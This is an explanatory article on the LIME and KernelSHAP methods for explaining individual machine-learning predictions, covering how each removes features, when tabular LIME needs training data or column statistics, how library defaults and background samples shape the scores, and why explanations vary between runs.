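# LIME explanations: whether they need the training data, and why they vary between runs

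## Explaining one prediction by altering the input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to those outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original paper by January 2025.

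People who use LIME soon ask whether it needs the model's training data and whether it gives the same explanation when run twice. Each question combines several different ones, so the usual answers, "no" and "not always", are too simple.

### Black-box models and single predictions

A black-box model is a model that the explainer can only query, by sending an input and reading the output. Some models can't be inspected at all, such as a bank's credit model that sits behind a web service. More often, someone could open the model up, but would find a thousand decision trees or several million numbers and couldn't work out from them why the bank refused an applicant's loan. LIME ignores the inside of the model, so the same procedure works on a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote) and on a neural network.

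Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation is a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can use their knowledge of flu to judge whether those reasons make sense.

An explanation can also show that a model gets the right answers for bad reasons. The same researchers trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a collection of online discussions. It scored 94% on posts held back from training, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so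 the accuracy score could not reveal the problem.

Explaining one prediction is also easier than explaining a whole model, because a model too complex to summarize briefly may still behave simply near one input. The explanation only needs local fidelity, which means it must match the model's outputs near that input but may be wrong elsewhere. For example, a feature that matters a great deal across all patients may have no effect on the prediction for a particular patient.

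### Alter, query, weight, fit

Take a spam filter and an email with the subject line "Free prize". The filter puts the probability of spam at 0.90, and the recipient wants to know why. (These are made-up numbers, small enough to check by hand.)

LIME starts by making altered copies of the input, called perturbed samples. For text, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), this usually means deleting words. A two-word text has four versions: both words, either word alone, and an empty line. LIME then runs the filter on every version and records the outputs.

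LIME then gives more weight to versions closer to the original, because the explanation should describe how the filter behaves near this email. The proximity kernel is the rule that converts distance from the original into a weight, and the kernel width is a number that sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Suppose that each deleted word halves the weight.

| Version of the subject line | Filter's spam probability | Weight |
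|---|---|---|
| Free prize | 0.90 | 1 |
| Free | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| prize | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Last, LIME fits a linear formula to the answers, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. Here the result is:

spam probability ≈ −0.03 + 0.50 × ("free" is present) + 0.40 × ("prize" is present)

This formula is the local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black-box model near one input. Its coefficients are the explanation. The word "free" raised the score by about 0.50 and "prize" raised it by about 0.40. The two yes-or-no statements in brackets are the interpretable features. The filter may use different features, such as strings of numbers that encode the meanings of words, which the recipient never has to look at.

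The surrogate only approximates the filter. It gives the full subject line a score of 0.87, while the filter gave it 0.90. The two words together raise the filter's score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a linear formula of this kind can't represent that interaction.

Real emails are longer, and a fifty-word message has more than a quadrillion versions. LIME therefore tries a random selection, often a few thousand, and usually reports only the handful of words with the most influence. Two runs can disagree because of this random selection, though it is harmless in principle.

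### What stands in for an absent feature

Deleting a word is easy because most text models accept a shorter text. But a credit model that requires age, income and existing debt will not run if income is missing. Entering zero doesn't remove income from the application, because the model will score the applicant as someone with no income.

This difficulty is general. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods that remove features and observe how the output changes. Most models need every input, so each method needs a removal rule, which determines what replaces a feature treated as absent. Some methods substitute zero, some grey out or blur part of an image, and others draw a value from data. Blurring a photograph does not remove something as large as a mountain. Training a separate model for each subset of the features avoids substitutes,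 but twelve features would require 4,096 models, and the explanation would no longer describe the one model that the bank uses.

LIME's removal rule depends on the kind of input. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of an image, and neither operation requires any other texts or images. For a row in a table, it draws substitute values at random. Most of the disagreement over whether LIME needs training data is about where those values come from.

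### The Shapley value

Fitting a formula is one way to turn a pile of altered inputs into a score for each feature. The best-known alternative comes from game theory, where the problem is to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as follows. Let the players join the group one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. The value of a player is the average amount by which the group's worth rises when that player joins. In symbols,

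φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

where v gives the worth of any group, Pᵢ is the set of players who arrive before player i, and E is the average over all orders. Shapley had earlier shown that this is the only division that meets three simple conditions. Interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. In machine learning the features are the players, and the model's output is the worth.

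*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two features, fever and cough. The model assigns a risk score of 80 to a patient with both symptoms and about 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20. The prediction to explain is for a patient who has both symptoms.

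Suppose fever is considered first. Patients with a fever have an average score of 40, because half of them also have a cough, so fever adds 20 points. Cough then adds 40 by raising the score to 80. In the opposite order, cough adds 20 and fever adds 40. Each symptom's average over the two orders is 30, and together these shares make up the 60 points between this patient's score and the average. When the researchers asked 34 people how they would divide the 60 points, the most common answer was an even split.

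The shares also depend on how the calculation removes a symptom. It handled an absent symptom by averaging over patients with and without it. If "absent" instead means "the patient does not have it", the score stays at 0 until both symptoms have been added. Whichever is added second gets all 80 points, so each symptom's share averages 40 instead of 30, even though the model, the patient and the averaging over orders are unchanged. Averaging over patients requires some knowledge of how common the symptoms are, while filling in "no" requires no data.

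The number of orders in which features can be added grows from two with two features to 479 million with twelve, so practical methods estimate the Shapley value from a sample. KernelSHAP does this with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. As *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes, it fills in absent features with values from other cases in a background dataset.

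The two kinds of score are closely related but not interchangeable. For the "Free prize" email, with deletion as the removal rule, the Shapley values are 0.45 and 0.35. They sum to 0.80, the difference between the model's outputs for the full line and the empty one. The sum of LIME's scores, 0.50 and 0.40, has no such meaning. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes this as a weakness of LIME because a reader cannot add up the scores to check that the explanation is complete.

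### What "needing the training data" can mean

LIME trains its simple model on a new dataset of slightly modified copies of the input, not on the black-box model's training data, as an introduction to explanation methods from Carleton College points out. This partly supports the common claim that KernelSHAP needs background data and LIME does not. But it doesn't settle whether LIME needs the training data, because it leaves open what determines the values in the modified copies.

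A method might need the rows the model was trained on. An outside auditor who can query a bank's credit model but has no access to the bank's files could not use such a method.

A representative table of reasonably similar cases, such as last month's loan applications, can supply plausible ages and incomes even if the model never saw those cases in training. This is a weaker requirement than having the training data, and the auditor might be able to collect such a table. But a different table would supply different substitute values, which might lead to a different explanation.

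An even weaker requirement is summary statistics alone, such as the mean and spread of each numerical column and the frequency of each category. The bank could send these on a single page, without any individual customer's record.

According to the LIME library's documentation, its explainer for tables takes an argument named "training_data", which suggests that it needs the actual rows. But the explainer also accepts precomputed statistics. MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, uses this option in its own LIME tool, which passes the library a dummy table with one row of zeros and supplies the real statistics separately. Programmers with working code can therefore disagree about whether LIME needs a training table.

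### Two ways for an explanation to change

If you run LIME twice on a fifty-word email with the same filter and settings, it will draw a different random selection of altered copies each time. Any difference between the two explanations, called run-to-run instability, can only come from those random draws.

Setting sensitivity is a change in the explanation caused by a change in someone's choices, such as the kernel width, the substitute for an absent feature, or the table that supplies the substitutes. It can occur without any randomness. In the "Free prize" example, LIME could try every version, so repeated runs would give the same result. But weighting all four versions equally, instead of halving the weight for each deleted word, lowers the coefficients from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.45 and 0.35.

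*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) lists the sampling variance for a single data point and sensitivity to parameters such as the sample size as separate sources of uncertainty. Much other writing on LIME does not separate them. Knab and colleagues, for instance, define a single "stability issue" that covers repeated runs, the sampling method, small changes to the input and changes to the model.

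Run-to-run instability and sensitivity to settings need different remedies. More samples should reduce run-to-run instability. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends either a sampling procedure with no randomness or a fixed random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. A fixed seed makes the second run repeat the first, but it doesn't make the first run correct, and another seed might have ranked different words highest. More samples can't fix sensitivity to settings, because they don't show which kernel width to use.

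Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because its proximity weights discount distant samples. Ten years later, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* mentions LIME's "documented instability across repeated runs" as something readers already know. Both statements could be true, since the amount of noise may depend heavily on the model, the input and the number of samples.

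Random variation between runs also makes it hard to measure the effect of changing a setting. If two runs with identical settings disagree, a difference between explanations made with two kernel widths may be due to chance. KernelSHAP also draws random samples, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites the size of KernelSHAP's variance as one reason for adopting a noise floor, a level of random variation that a difference must exceed before it counts as an effect of the changed setting.

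## What LIME's paper and code require for text, images and tables

LIME is both an algorithm and a Python library that Ribeiro wrote to run it. The published algorithm takes no dataset. The library's explainers for text and images don't take one either, but its explainer for tables does.

### The published algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues define an explanation as the solution to a minimization problem:

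ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input and f is the black-box model, so f(x) might be the probability that an email is spam. G is a family of simple models, and g is one candidate from it for the local surrogate. L is the error g makes when it imitates f near x, πₓ is the proximity kernel that defines "near", and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. The explanation ξ(x) is the "argmin", which means the g that makes the sum of L and Ω(g) smallest.

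G could contain decision trees or lists of rules, but the paper works with linear formulas. The error is a weighted sum of squares, with one term for each perturbed sample:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each perturbed sample has two forms. The model receives z, such as an email with some words missing, and the surrogate receives z′, a row of ones and zeros that records which interpretable features are still present. Turning z′ into z requires a rule for how to remove the features marked zero.

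The kernel is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance zero has a weight of 1, a sample at distance σ has 0.37, and a sample at distance 2σ has 0.02.

The complexity penalty Ω sets a hard limit: it is zero if the formula uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best K features among hundreds would mean trying too many combinations, so the paper's method approximates the search. It selects K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, then fits those features again by least squares.

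The algorithm takes the classifier, the number of samples, the input in both its forms, the kernel and K, but no training set. Its running time doesn't depend on the size of any dataset. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took about ten minutes. The paper gives removal rules only for words and image patches, and the rule for a row of numbers comes from the library.

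The library also fits the formula differently. By default it uses ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients w to minimize

Σ πₓ(zᵢ) (f(zᵢ) − w₀ − w·z′ᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

with λ set to 1. The last term pulls every coefficient towards zero. It has little effect when thousands of samples have substantial weights, and a large effect when nearly all the weights are tiny.

Feature selection has also changed since the paper. According to LIME's documentation, LIME adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise picks those with the largest coefficients in a preliminary fit (the default is ten features). The paper's Lasso method is still available as an option. Two programs that run LIME can therefore pick different features from the same samples.

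### A five-word review

Suppose a classifier rates the review "The food was not good" as negative. LIME's library picks a number from one to five uniformly at random and deletes that many randomly chosen words from a copy of the review. It does this 4,999 times and adds the original text to make 5,000 samples.

The weights below follow from the library's default distance and kernel width for text.

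| Words deleted | Possible versions | Approximate number of samples | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0003 |

About a thousand queries use an empty review, which has almost no weight in the fit. The rest repeat thirty versions of the review many times, so for a text this short the random draws only affect how often each version appears.

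If deleting "not" from "The food was not good" makes the classifier's score fall sharply, LIME gives "not" a large coefficient. By default, the library deletes all occurrences of a repeated word together and reports one coefficient for it.

Closing up the gap left by a removed word can mislead a classifier that uses word order. For such classifiers, LIME's documentation describes a setting that treats each word position as a separate feature and replaces removed words with the string "UNKWORDZ". This string is a reference value that the user can change. So even for text, the user may have to choose a reference value, but they still need no data.

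### An image cut into patches

LIME first divides an image into super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, because an explanation that listed thousands of separate pixels would be useless. Each patch becomes one yes-or-no feature. The library makes 1,000 samples by default, and in every sample each patch has a 50% chance of being hidden.

Ribeiro and colleagues hid patches by turning them grey. The library instead fills a hidden patch with that patch's own average colour, unless the user specifies a colour. The difference can matter. A patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after averaging, so hiding it will probably change the model's output very little, but turning it grey could change the output a lot. In a version of LIME for the R programming language, the default fill is grey and the default number of patches is 50, according to its manual, *Local Interpretable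 Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, 2022).

If LIME divides a photograph into 50 patches and hides each with probability one-half, more than 95% of samples keep between 18 and 32 patches, so the model almost never receives the photograph with just one patch missing. The Python library's default kernel gives a sample with half its patches hidden a weight of 0.50, so the explanation mostly describes how the model responds to the photograph with about half its patches hidden.

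LIME explains each class separately. For one photograph, Inception's three most likely labels were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and the paper shows a different set of patches for each. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the presence or absence of patches can't explain every prediction, such as when a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

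LIME's image explainer has no argument for training data, and its code computes no means or standard deviations from such data. Its documentation could suggest otherwise, because it says that the explainer draws numerical features "according to the means and stds in the training data". The same words appear in the description of the explainer for tables, where they are accurate.

### A row in a table

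Suppose a bank's model has refused a loan to a 34-year-old who earns 41,000 a year and rents a home. The user gives the LIME library a table of earlier applications. With the default settings, the library works as follows.

1. It divides each numerical column of the supplied table into four ranges, each holding about a quarter of the rows. If the ages divide at 28, 39 and 52, the applicant is in the range from 28 to 39. For each range, the library records the average, the spread and the limits.
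2. To make an artificial applicant, it draws one range for each numerical column, in proportion to the number of supplied rows in that range. For a categorical column it draws a category by its frequency. If 60% of earlier applicants owned their homes, about 60% of the artificial ones will too.
3. It draws a number within each chosen range, from a bell curve with that range's average and spread, cut off at the range's limits. For the range from 39 to 52, this might give an age of 44.7.
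4. It gives each column a 1 if the artificial applicant is in the same range or category as the real one, and a 0 otherwise.
5. It sends the drawn values to the model, and fits a weighted ridge regression that predicts the model's outputs from the ones and zeros.

The explanation might contain a line such as "28 < age ≤ 39: +0.12", which compares people in the applicant's age range with people outside it. An artificial applicant aged 29 counts as having the same age as the real one, although the model might treat 29 and 34 very differently. If the model's output jumps at 30, for example, the surrogate can't show it.

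The real applicant does not affect steps 1 to 3. Two newly created explainers with the same random seed and the same table will produce the same 4,999 artificial people, even for different applicants. Only the ones and zeros and the resulting weights will differ. The samples are altered copies of the input for text and images, but for tables they are invented people with statistics like those of the supplied table.

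According to the library's tutorial, tabular explainers, unlike the text explainer, "need a training set" because the library computes statistics on each column. This is true by default, but the five steps use only those statistics, and none of the supplied rows reaches the model.

One optional way of forming the ranges fits a small decision tree to each column to find the most informative boundaries. The user must then supply the correct answer for every row as well as the table.

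### Supplying statistics instead of rows

The "training_data_stats" argument accepts precomputed statistics. LIME's documentation lists six required entries: the averages, spreads, minimums and maximums of the ranges, the possible values of each feature, and the frequencies of those values.

In *lime tabular*, the library's source file for tables, the argument "training_data" has no default value, so a program that omits it stops with an error. The code uses this array to count the columns, but the values in it don't affect the explanation if the user has supplied statistics and left the division into ranges switched on. In that case, the user needs only a placeholder with the right number of columns, which is why the row of zeros in the MindSpore tool works.

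However, the documentation's list is incomplete. The library reads the boundaries between ranges from a seventh, optional entry called "bins". Without it, the library can't assign the age of 34 to a range. It compares 34 itself with the range numbers 0 to 3, finds no match, and marks the age as different for every artificial applicant. A bank that supplied only the six listed entries would get a meaningless coefficient for age.

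If a user switches off the division into ranges, the library draws each numerical value from a bell curve with the average and spread of the whole column. It calculates both from the "training_data" array, even if the user has supplied statistics. If that array were just a placeholder row of zeros, most of the artificial applicants would be between −3 and 3 years old, and the library would give no warning.

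When the ranges are off, LIME draws values around the column's average, which may be far from the applicant's own value. If the average age is 40 with a standard deviation of 12, only about eight of 5,000 artificial applicants will be within five years of an 80-year-old. The option "sample_around_instance" centres the draws on the applicant's own age instead. In *lime tabular*, this option has no effect under the default settings because it works only when the ranges are off.

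Even when the option works, the library still takes the spread from the supplied array. If the table contains only numbers, a user with no data could invent that array. For example, the library would accept two made-up rows with ages 28 and 52, which have an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 12. The user then needs no real data, but the spread becomes one more setting to guess.

The R version may need more than each column's average and spread. Hvitfeldt and colleagues explain that when the user switches off the ranges, it estimates the whole shape of each column's distribution by default and uses a bell curve only on request.

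### Foul-smelling mushrooms

The tutorial checks one coefficient against the model. Its random forest of 500 trees uses 22 categorical features to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and it classifies every held-out mushroom correctly. The forest gives a probability of 1.0 that one mushroom with a foul odour is poisonous. LIME's coefficient for "odor=foul" is about 0.25 (the tutorial gives 0.24 in one place and 0.26 in another).

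To test this, the tutorial changes only the odour, trying each of the eight alternatives. The probability of "poisonous" falls to 0.70 with no odour, but only to between 0.86 and 0.89 with any of the other seven. The average, weighted by how common each odour is in the training data, is 0.77. This is a drop of 0.23, close to LIME's coefficient.

The two numbers needn't agree exactly, because the test changes only the odour, while LIME's artificial mushrooms differ from the original in many features. A close match for one feature of one mushroom is also weak evidence about LIME in general.

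The example is more useful for showing how the supplied data affects the answer. About 59% of the training mushrooms without a foul odour have no odour at all, and this alternative lowers the probability most. If the eight alternatives were equally common, the average probability would be 0.86 and the measured change would shrink from 0.23 to 0.14, even with the same mushroom and forest. LIME draws odours by their frequency in the supplied table, so a table with different frequencies would probably move its coefficient in the same direction.

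### Kernel widths and other defaults

The library's code uses the square root of the paper's kernel, so its kernel is exp(−D²/(2ν²)) for a width of ν. The same width therefore gives distant samples more weight in the code than in the paper's formula.

For tables, LIME's documentation and code both give the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. Theoretical work on LIME sometimes puts the 0.75 inside the square root. For a table with 14 columns, the first formula gives 2.81 and the second gives 3.24.

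The default has a surprising consequence. When the ranges are on, the distance between the applicant and an artificial person is the square root of the number of columns marked 0. If k of d columns differ, the weight works out as

exp(−k / (1.125 d))

An artificial person who differs from the applicant in every column has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. In a table of numbers, a typical artificial person differs in three quarters of the columns and has a weight of 0.51. Weights that never fall below 0.41 give little of the protection from sampling noise that Ribeiro and colleagues argued they provide. Such high weights also make the surrogate closer to a summary of the model's behaviour across the whole supplied table than to a description of its behaviour near one person.

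Other packages use different defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, which wraps the Python library for another toolkit, sets the kernel width for tables to 25. With 14 columns divided into ranges, a person who differs in every column would still have a weight of 0.99, so the kernel would barely lower anyone's weight. The R version by default measures distance in tables with Gower's formula, which averages the differences over the columns. According to Hvitfeldt and colleagues, the kernel width is used only if the user picks another distance. "LIME with default settings" therefore doesn't fully describe an experiment on tables unless the package is also named.

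The Python library's defaults are below. The widths for text and images are equivalent despite their very different values, because the code for text multiplies its distances by 100.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data besides the input | None | None | A training table, or statistics from one and a placeholder array |
| Replacement for an absent feature | None, because the library deletes the word; "UNKWORDZ" if each position is a separate feature | The patch's average colour, or a colour the user chooses | No fixed value; a random draw based on the supplied data |
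| Number of samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine | Euclidean (straight-line) |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

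## How Shapley methods use a background sample, and what LIME uses instead

KernelSHAP users must supply a table of background rows, which is the main reason people contrast the method with LIME. But the two methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, created KernelSHAP by keeping LIME's linear surrogate and changing its weights. Comparing the two shows which step creates the need for data.

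### KernelSHAP step by step

The bank's applicant from the earlier example is 34, earns 41,000 and rents a home. The user gives KernelSHAP a background sample, such as 100 earlier applications, and the method then works as follows.

1. It chooses a set of features to keep, such as age alone.
2. It fills in the other features from one background row. If that row describes a 52-year-old homeowner who earns 60,000, the model receives a 34-year-old homeowner who earns 60,000.
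3. It does the same with each of the other 99 rows and averages the 100 outputs.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 for many other sets of features.
5. It fits a linear formula that predicts these averages from ones and zeros, which mark the features that each set keeps. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

The average in step 3 is the worth of a set of features in Shapley's formula:

v(S) = (1/b) Σⱼ f(x on S, zⱼ elsewhere)

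Here S is the set of features to keep, x is the applicant, b is the number of background rows and zⱼ is row j.

KernelSHAP fills all the gaps from one background row at a time, so the income of 60,000 and the owned home come from the same person, whereas tabular LIME draws each column separately. KernelSHAP can still produce implausible mixtures, such as a 19-year-old applicant with someone else's 30-year work history. Lundberg and Lee's definition avoids this by averaging only over cases that share the applicant's kept values. Few background rows match an applicant that closely, so KernelSHAP approximates this average by using every row, which assumes the features are independent of each other.

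The regression in step 5 weights each set of features by the Shapley kernel:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

M is the number of features, s is the number that the set keeps, and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has a weight of 0.125. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the background.

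The theory behind Shapley methods has no penalty for complexity, but SHAP, the Python library for these methods, has selected only the top ten features by default since version 0.47.0.

LIME gives a sample less weight the more features it changes, whereas the Shapley kernel does not measure proximity. With 15 features, the Shapley kernel gives a sample that keeps one feature the same weight as a sample that keeps 14, and 1,716 times the weight of a sample that keeps seven. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two kernels and found that they divide a model's non-linear effects among the features differently.

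The "Free prize" email shows how the regression works. The spam filter gave 0.90 to the full line, 0.40 to "Free", 0.30 to "prize" and 0.10 to the empty line. The infinite weights fix the surrogate's starting value at 0.10 and the sum of the two scores at 0.80. Alone, "Free" adds 0.30 and "prize" adds 0.20, which leaves 0.30 of the 0.80 to divide. Least squares splits it evenly because the two one-word versions have equal weight, and this again gives the Shapley values of 0.45 and 0.35. The calculation used no background data because it removed words by deleting them.

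### The price of a background

KernelSHAP needs at least n × b model calls for n feature sets and b background rows, according to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021). LIME needs N calls, one for each perturbed sample.

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP uses 2M + 2,048 feature sets by default, where M is the number of features. For a model with twelve features that is 2,072 sets, so KernelSHAP makes 207,200 model calls with a background of 100 rows and 2,072 with a single row. LIME makes 5,000 by default.

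KernelSHAP uses the extra model calls to average over the whole background before the regression. Tabular LIME fills each sample with one random draw, so only the regression averages out the noise. A fair comparison of compute would therefore set both methods to the same accuracy, which the default settings don't do.

Still, the multiplication makes large backgrounds slow to use. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 borrowers, using 1,024 feature sets per borrower and 100 background rows, or roughly 920 million model calls. In an example from InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a background of 455 rows triggers a warning about slow running times. Users therefore tend to choose small samples, and the documentation for the R package kernelshap describes 50 to 500 rows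 as typical.

### Four numbers and two backgrounds

Geada and colleagues use a model that adds four numbers, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, to show what the background does. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the output is 10.

If the background is a single row of zeros, restoring the first number raises the output by 1, whichever other numbers have already been restored. Its Shapley value is therefore 1, and the four values are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

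Now suppose the background values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. An absent number contributes 5 on average, so restoring the first number changes the average output by 1 − 5 = −4. The four scores are −4, −3, −2 and −1. Added to the average output of 20, they again give 10. Lundberg and Lee's general rule for a linear model with independent features is that a feature's score equals its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background average.

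Both sets of scores are correct, although they rank the features in opposite orders of size. Geada and colleagues call the negative scores less intuitive and a poor reflection of the model. That judgement seems too harsh. If the question is why this output is 10 when a typical output is 20, the first number really is the most important reason, because it is the furthest below average. (LIME's default settings would give 1 and 2 equal scores here, as both fall in the lowest of its four ranges.)

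When the researchers drew 100 random background rows, the scores were −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, measured from an average output of 20.36. The small differences from −4, −3, −2 and −1 come from random sampling. The average of 100 values typically differs from 5 by about 0.29, and using 10,000 rows would reduce that to 0.03. Adding rows would not bring the scores back to 1, 2, 3 and 4, because that change came from choosing a different background. KernelSHAP scores can therefore change both from run to run and with the choice of settings.

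### How many rows are enough

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the effect of drawing the background sample at random. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions, then explained its predictions for the 13,476 admissions they had held back. They used DeepExplainer, a faster Shapley method for neural networks that takes a background sample, like KernelSHAP. For each of several background sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds and compared the results.

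Larger backgrounds gave steadier scores. The variance of the scores for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Across the 21 variables, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance by a factor of 5 to 23. Statistical theory predicts a factor of about ten for independent random draws.

The order of importance stabilized more slowly. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings list neighbouring variables in the same order, agreement rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The most and least important variables changed rank less than those in the middle. These rankings summarize thousands of patients, which should average out some of the noise, so rankings for a single patient are probably less stable.

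Hwang and colleagues studied individual explanations from methods including KernelSHAP. They used four datasets about credit, income and diabetes, and five types of model. They kept the trained model fixed and explained each case five times, each time with a different random background of 100 rows. The table gives KernelSHAP's results for one type of neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree on the top feature |
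|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Across five runs of the explanation, the number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and no feature was in the top three more than three times. This case was unusual. The median applicant in the same dataset had three features that reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

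The scores for Give Me Some Credit changed little between runs, although the results look alarming. The overall numerical distance between runs almost never passed the study's threshold. But when several features have similar scores, a small shift is enough to reorder them. This would be a serious problem for a bank that must tell a borrower the main reason for a refusal, but it might not be for an analyst who reads the scores as approximate numbers.

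More background rows also made the top three features more consistent between runs. For the same network on Give Me Some Credit, they differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 rows and in 19% with 1,600. This model has ten features, so the study's budget of 1,024 feature sets covered every possible set, and the disagreement probably came from the choice of background rows. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 possible sets, more than the budget allowed. Even with all 790 training rows in the background, the top three differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks. Most of this disagreement presumably comes from the random choice of feature sets, which a larger background can't fix.

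### Which rows to use

Clustering is a common way to keep the background small. The k-means algorithm sorts the training rows into, say, 100 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a background row. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the explanation that used the full training data, compared with 6% for 100 random rows. Because the cluster centres differ from the training data, they can give the same unrepresentative explanation every time.

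Geada and colleagues reached a more favourable view of k-means when they tested it on a random forest that predicts house prices in California. They compared explanations based on 100 cluster centres, random training rows and all 16,512 training rows, and found the three highly similar. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Geada and colleagues compared the sizes of the scores. In the credit data, the k-means scores were also numerically close to the full-data scores, although three to eight times further away than those from random rows, but the k-means rankings often differed from the full-data rankings.

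To compare ordinary housing blocks with the cheapest ones, the researchers in the California experiment also generated a background of artificial blocks for which the forest predicted roughly the lowest price in the training data. Nearly all the scores became positive, because almost every feature of an ordinary block makes it more expensive than the cheapest ones. With the training data as background, the scores instead explain why a block costs more or less than average.

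### The removal rule decides whether a method needs data

LIME has no background sample, but it may still face some of these difficulties. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) provides a way to test this. It describes each method by three choices: how it removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the results as scores. LIME and KernelSHAP both examine a single prediction, so they differ in how they remove features and summarize the results.

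The table lists them with two other Shapley methods from the same classification, Quantitative Input Influence (QII) and the 2010 version of the Interactions Method for Explanation (IME).

| Method | Replacement for an absent feature | Summary | What the replacement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for images | A default value, such as grey | Weighted linear fit | A choice of value |
| LIME for tables | A random draw that differs from the original value | Weighted linear fit | Statistics on each column |
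| KernelSHAP | Values from background rows | Shapley value | A sample of rows |
| QII | A separate random draw for each column | Shapley value | The distribution of each column |
| IME (2010) | Any value in the feature's range, all equally likely | Shapley value | The limits of each feature |

The last column follows from the second. Methods that use the same summary can have very different data requirements. IME, for example, computes Shapley values from little more than each feature's lowest and highest values. Covert and colleagues conclude that removal rules are interchangeable between methods. In the longer version of their work, they created and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices.

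KernelSHAP can run without a sample if the user supplies a fixed reference value. SHAP's documentation says that with a background of zeros, missing features are set to zero, and it suggests a single reference value as one option for larger problems. The R package's documentation recommends one row of "off" values when the data has natural ones, such as blank pixels in images of handwritten digits. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) defines KernelSHAP with every absent feature multiplied by zero, so its definition needs no background. For text and images, SHAP offers masking functions that serve the same purpose as deleting words or hiding patches in LIME.

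The popular claim compares LIME on text or images with KernelSHAP on tables. On the same kind of input, the two methods need similar data. Geada and colleagues wanted to explain business rules that had no training data, but tabular LIME uses a training set, so they wrote a modified version that works without one.

A bank can run tabular LIME from column statistics, while KernelSHAP's usual removal rule needs complete rows. But a Shapley method can also run from statistics. Lundberg and Lee describe a further approximation that replaces absent features with their averages, so it needs only one row of averages. This approximation is exact if the model is linear and the features are independent, but may be poor otherwise.

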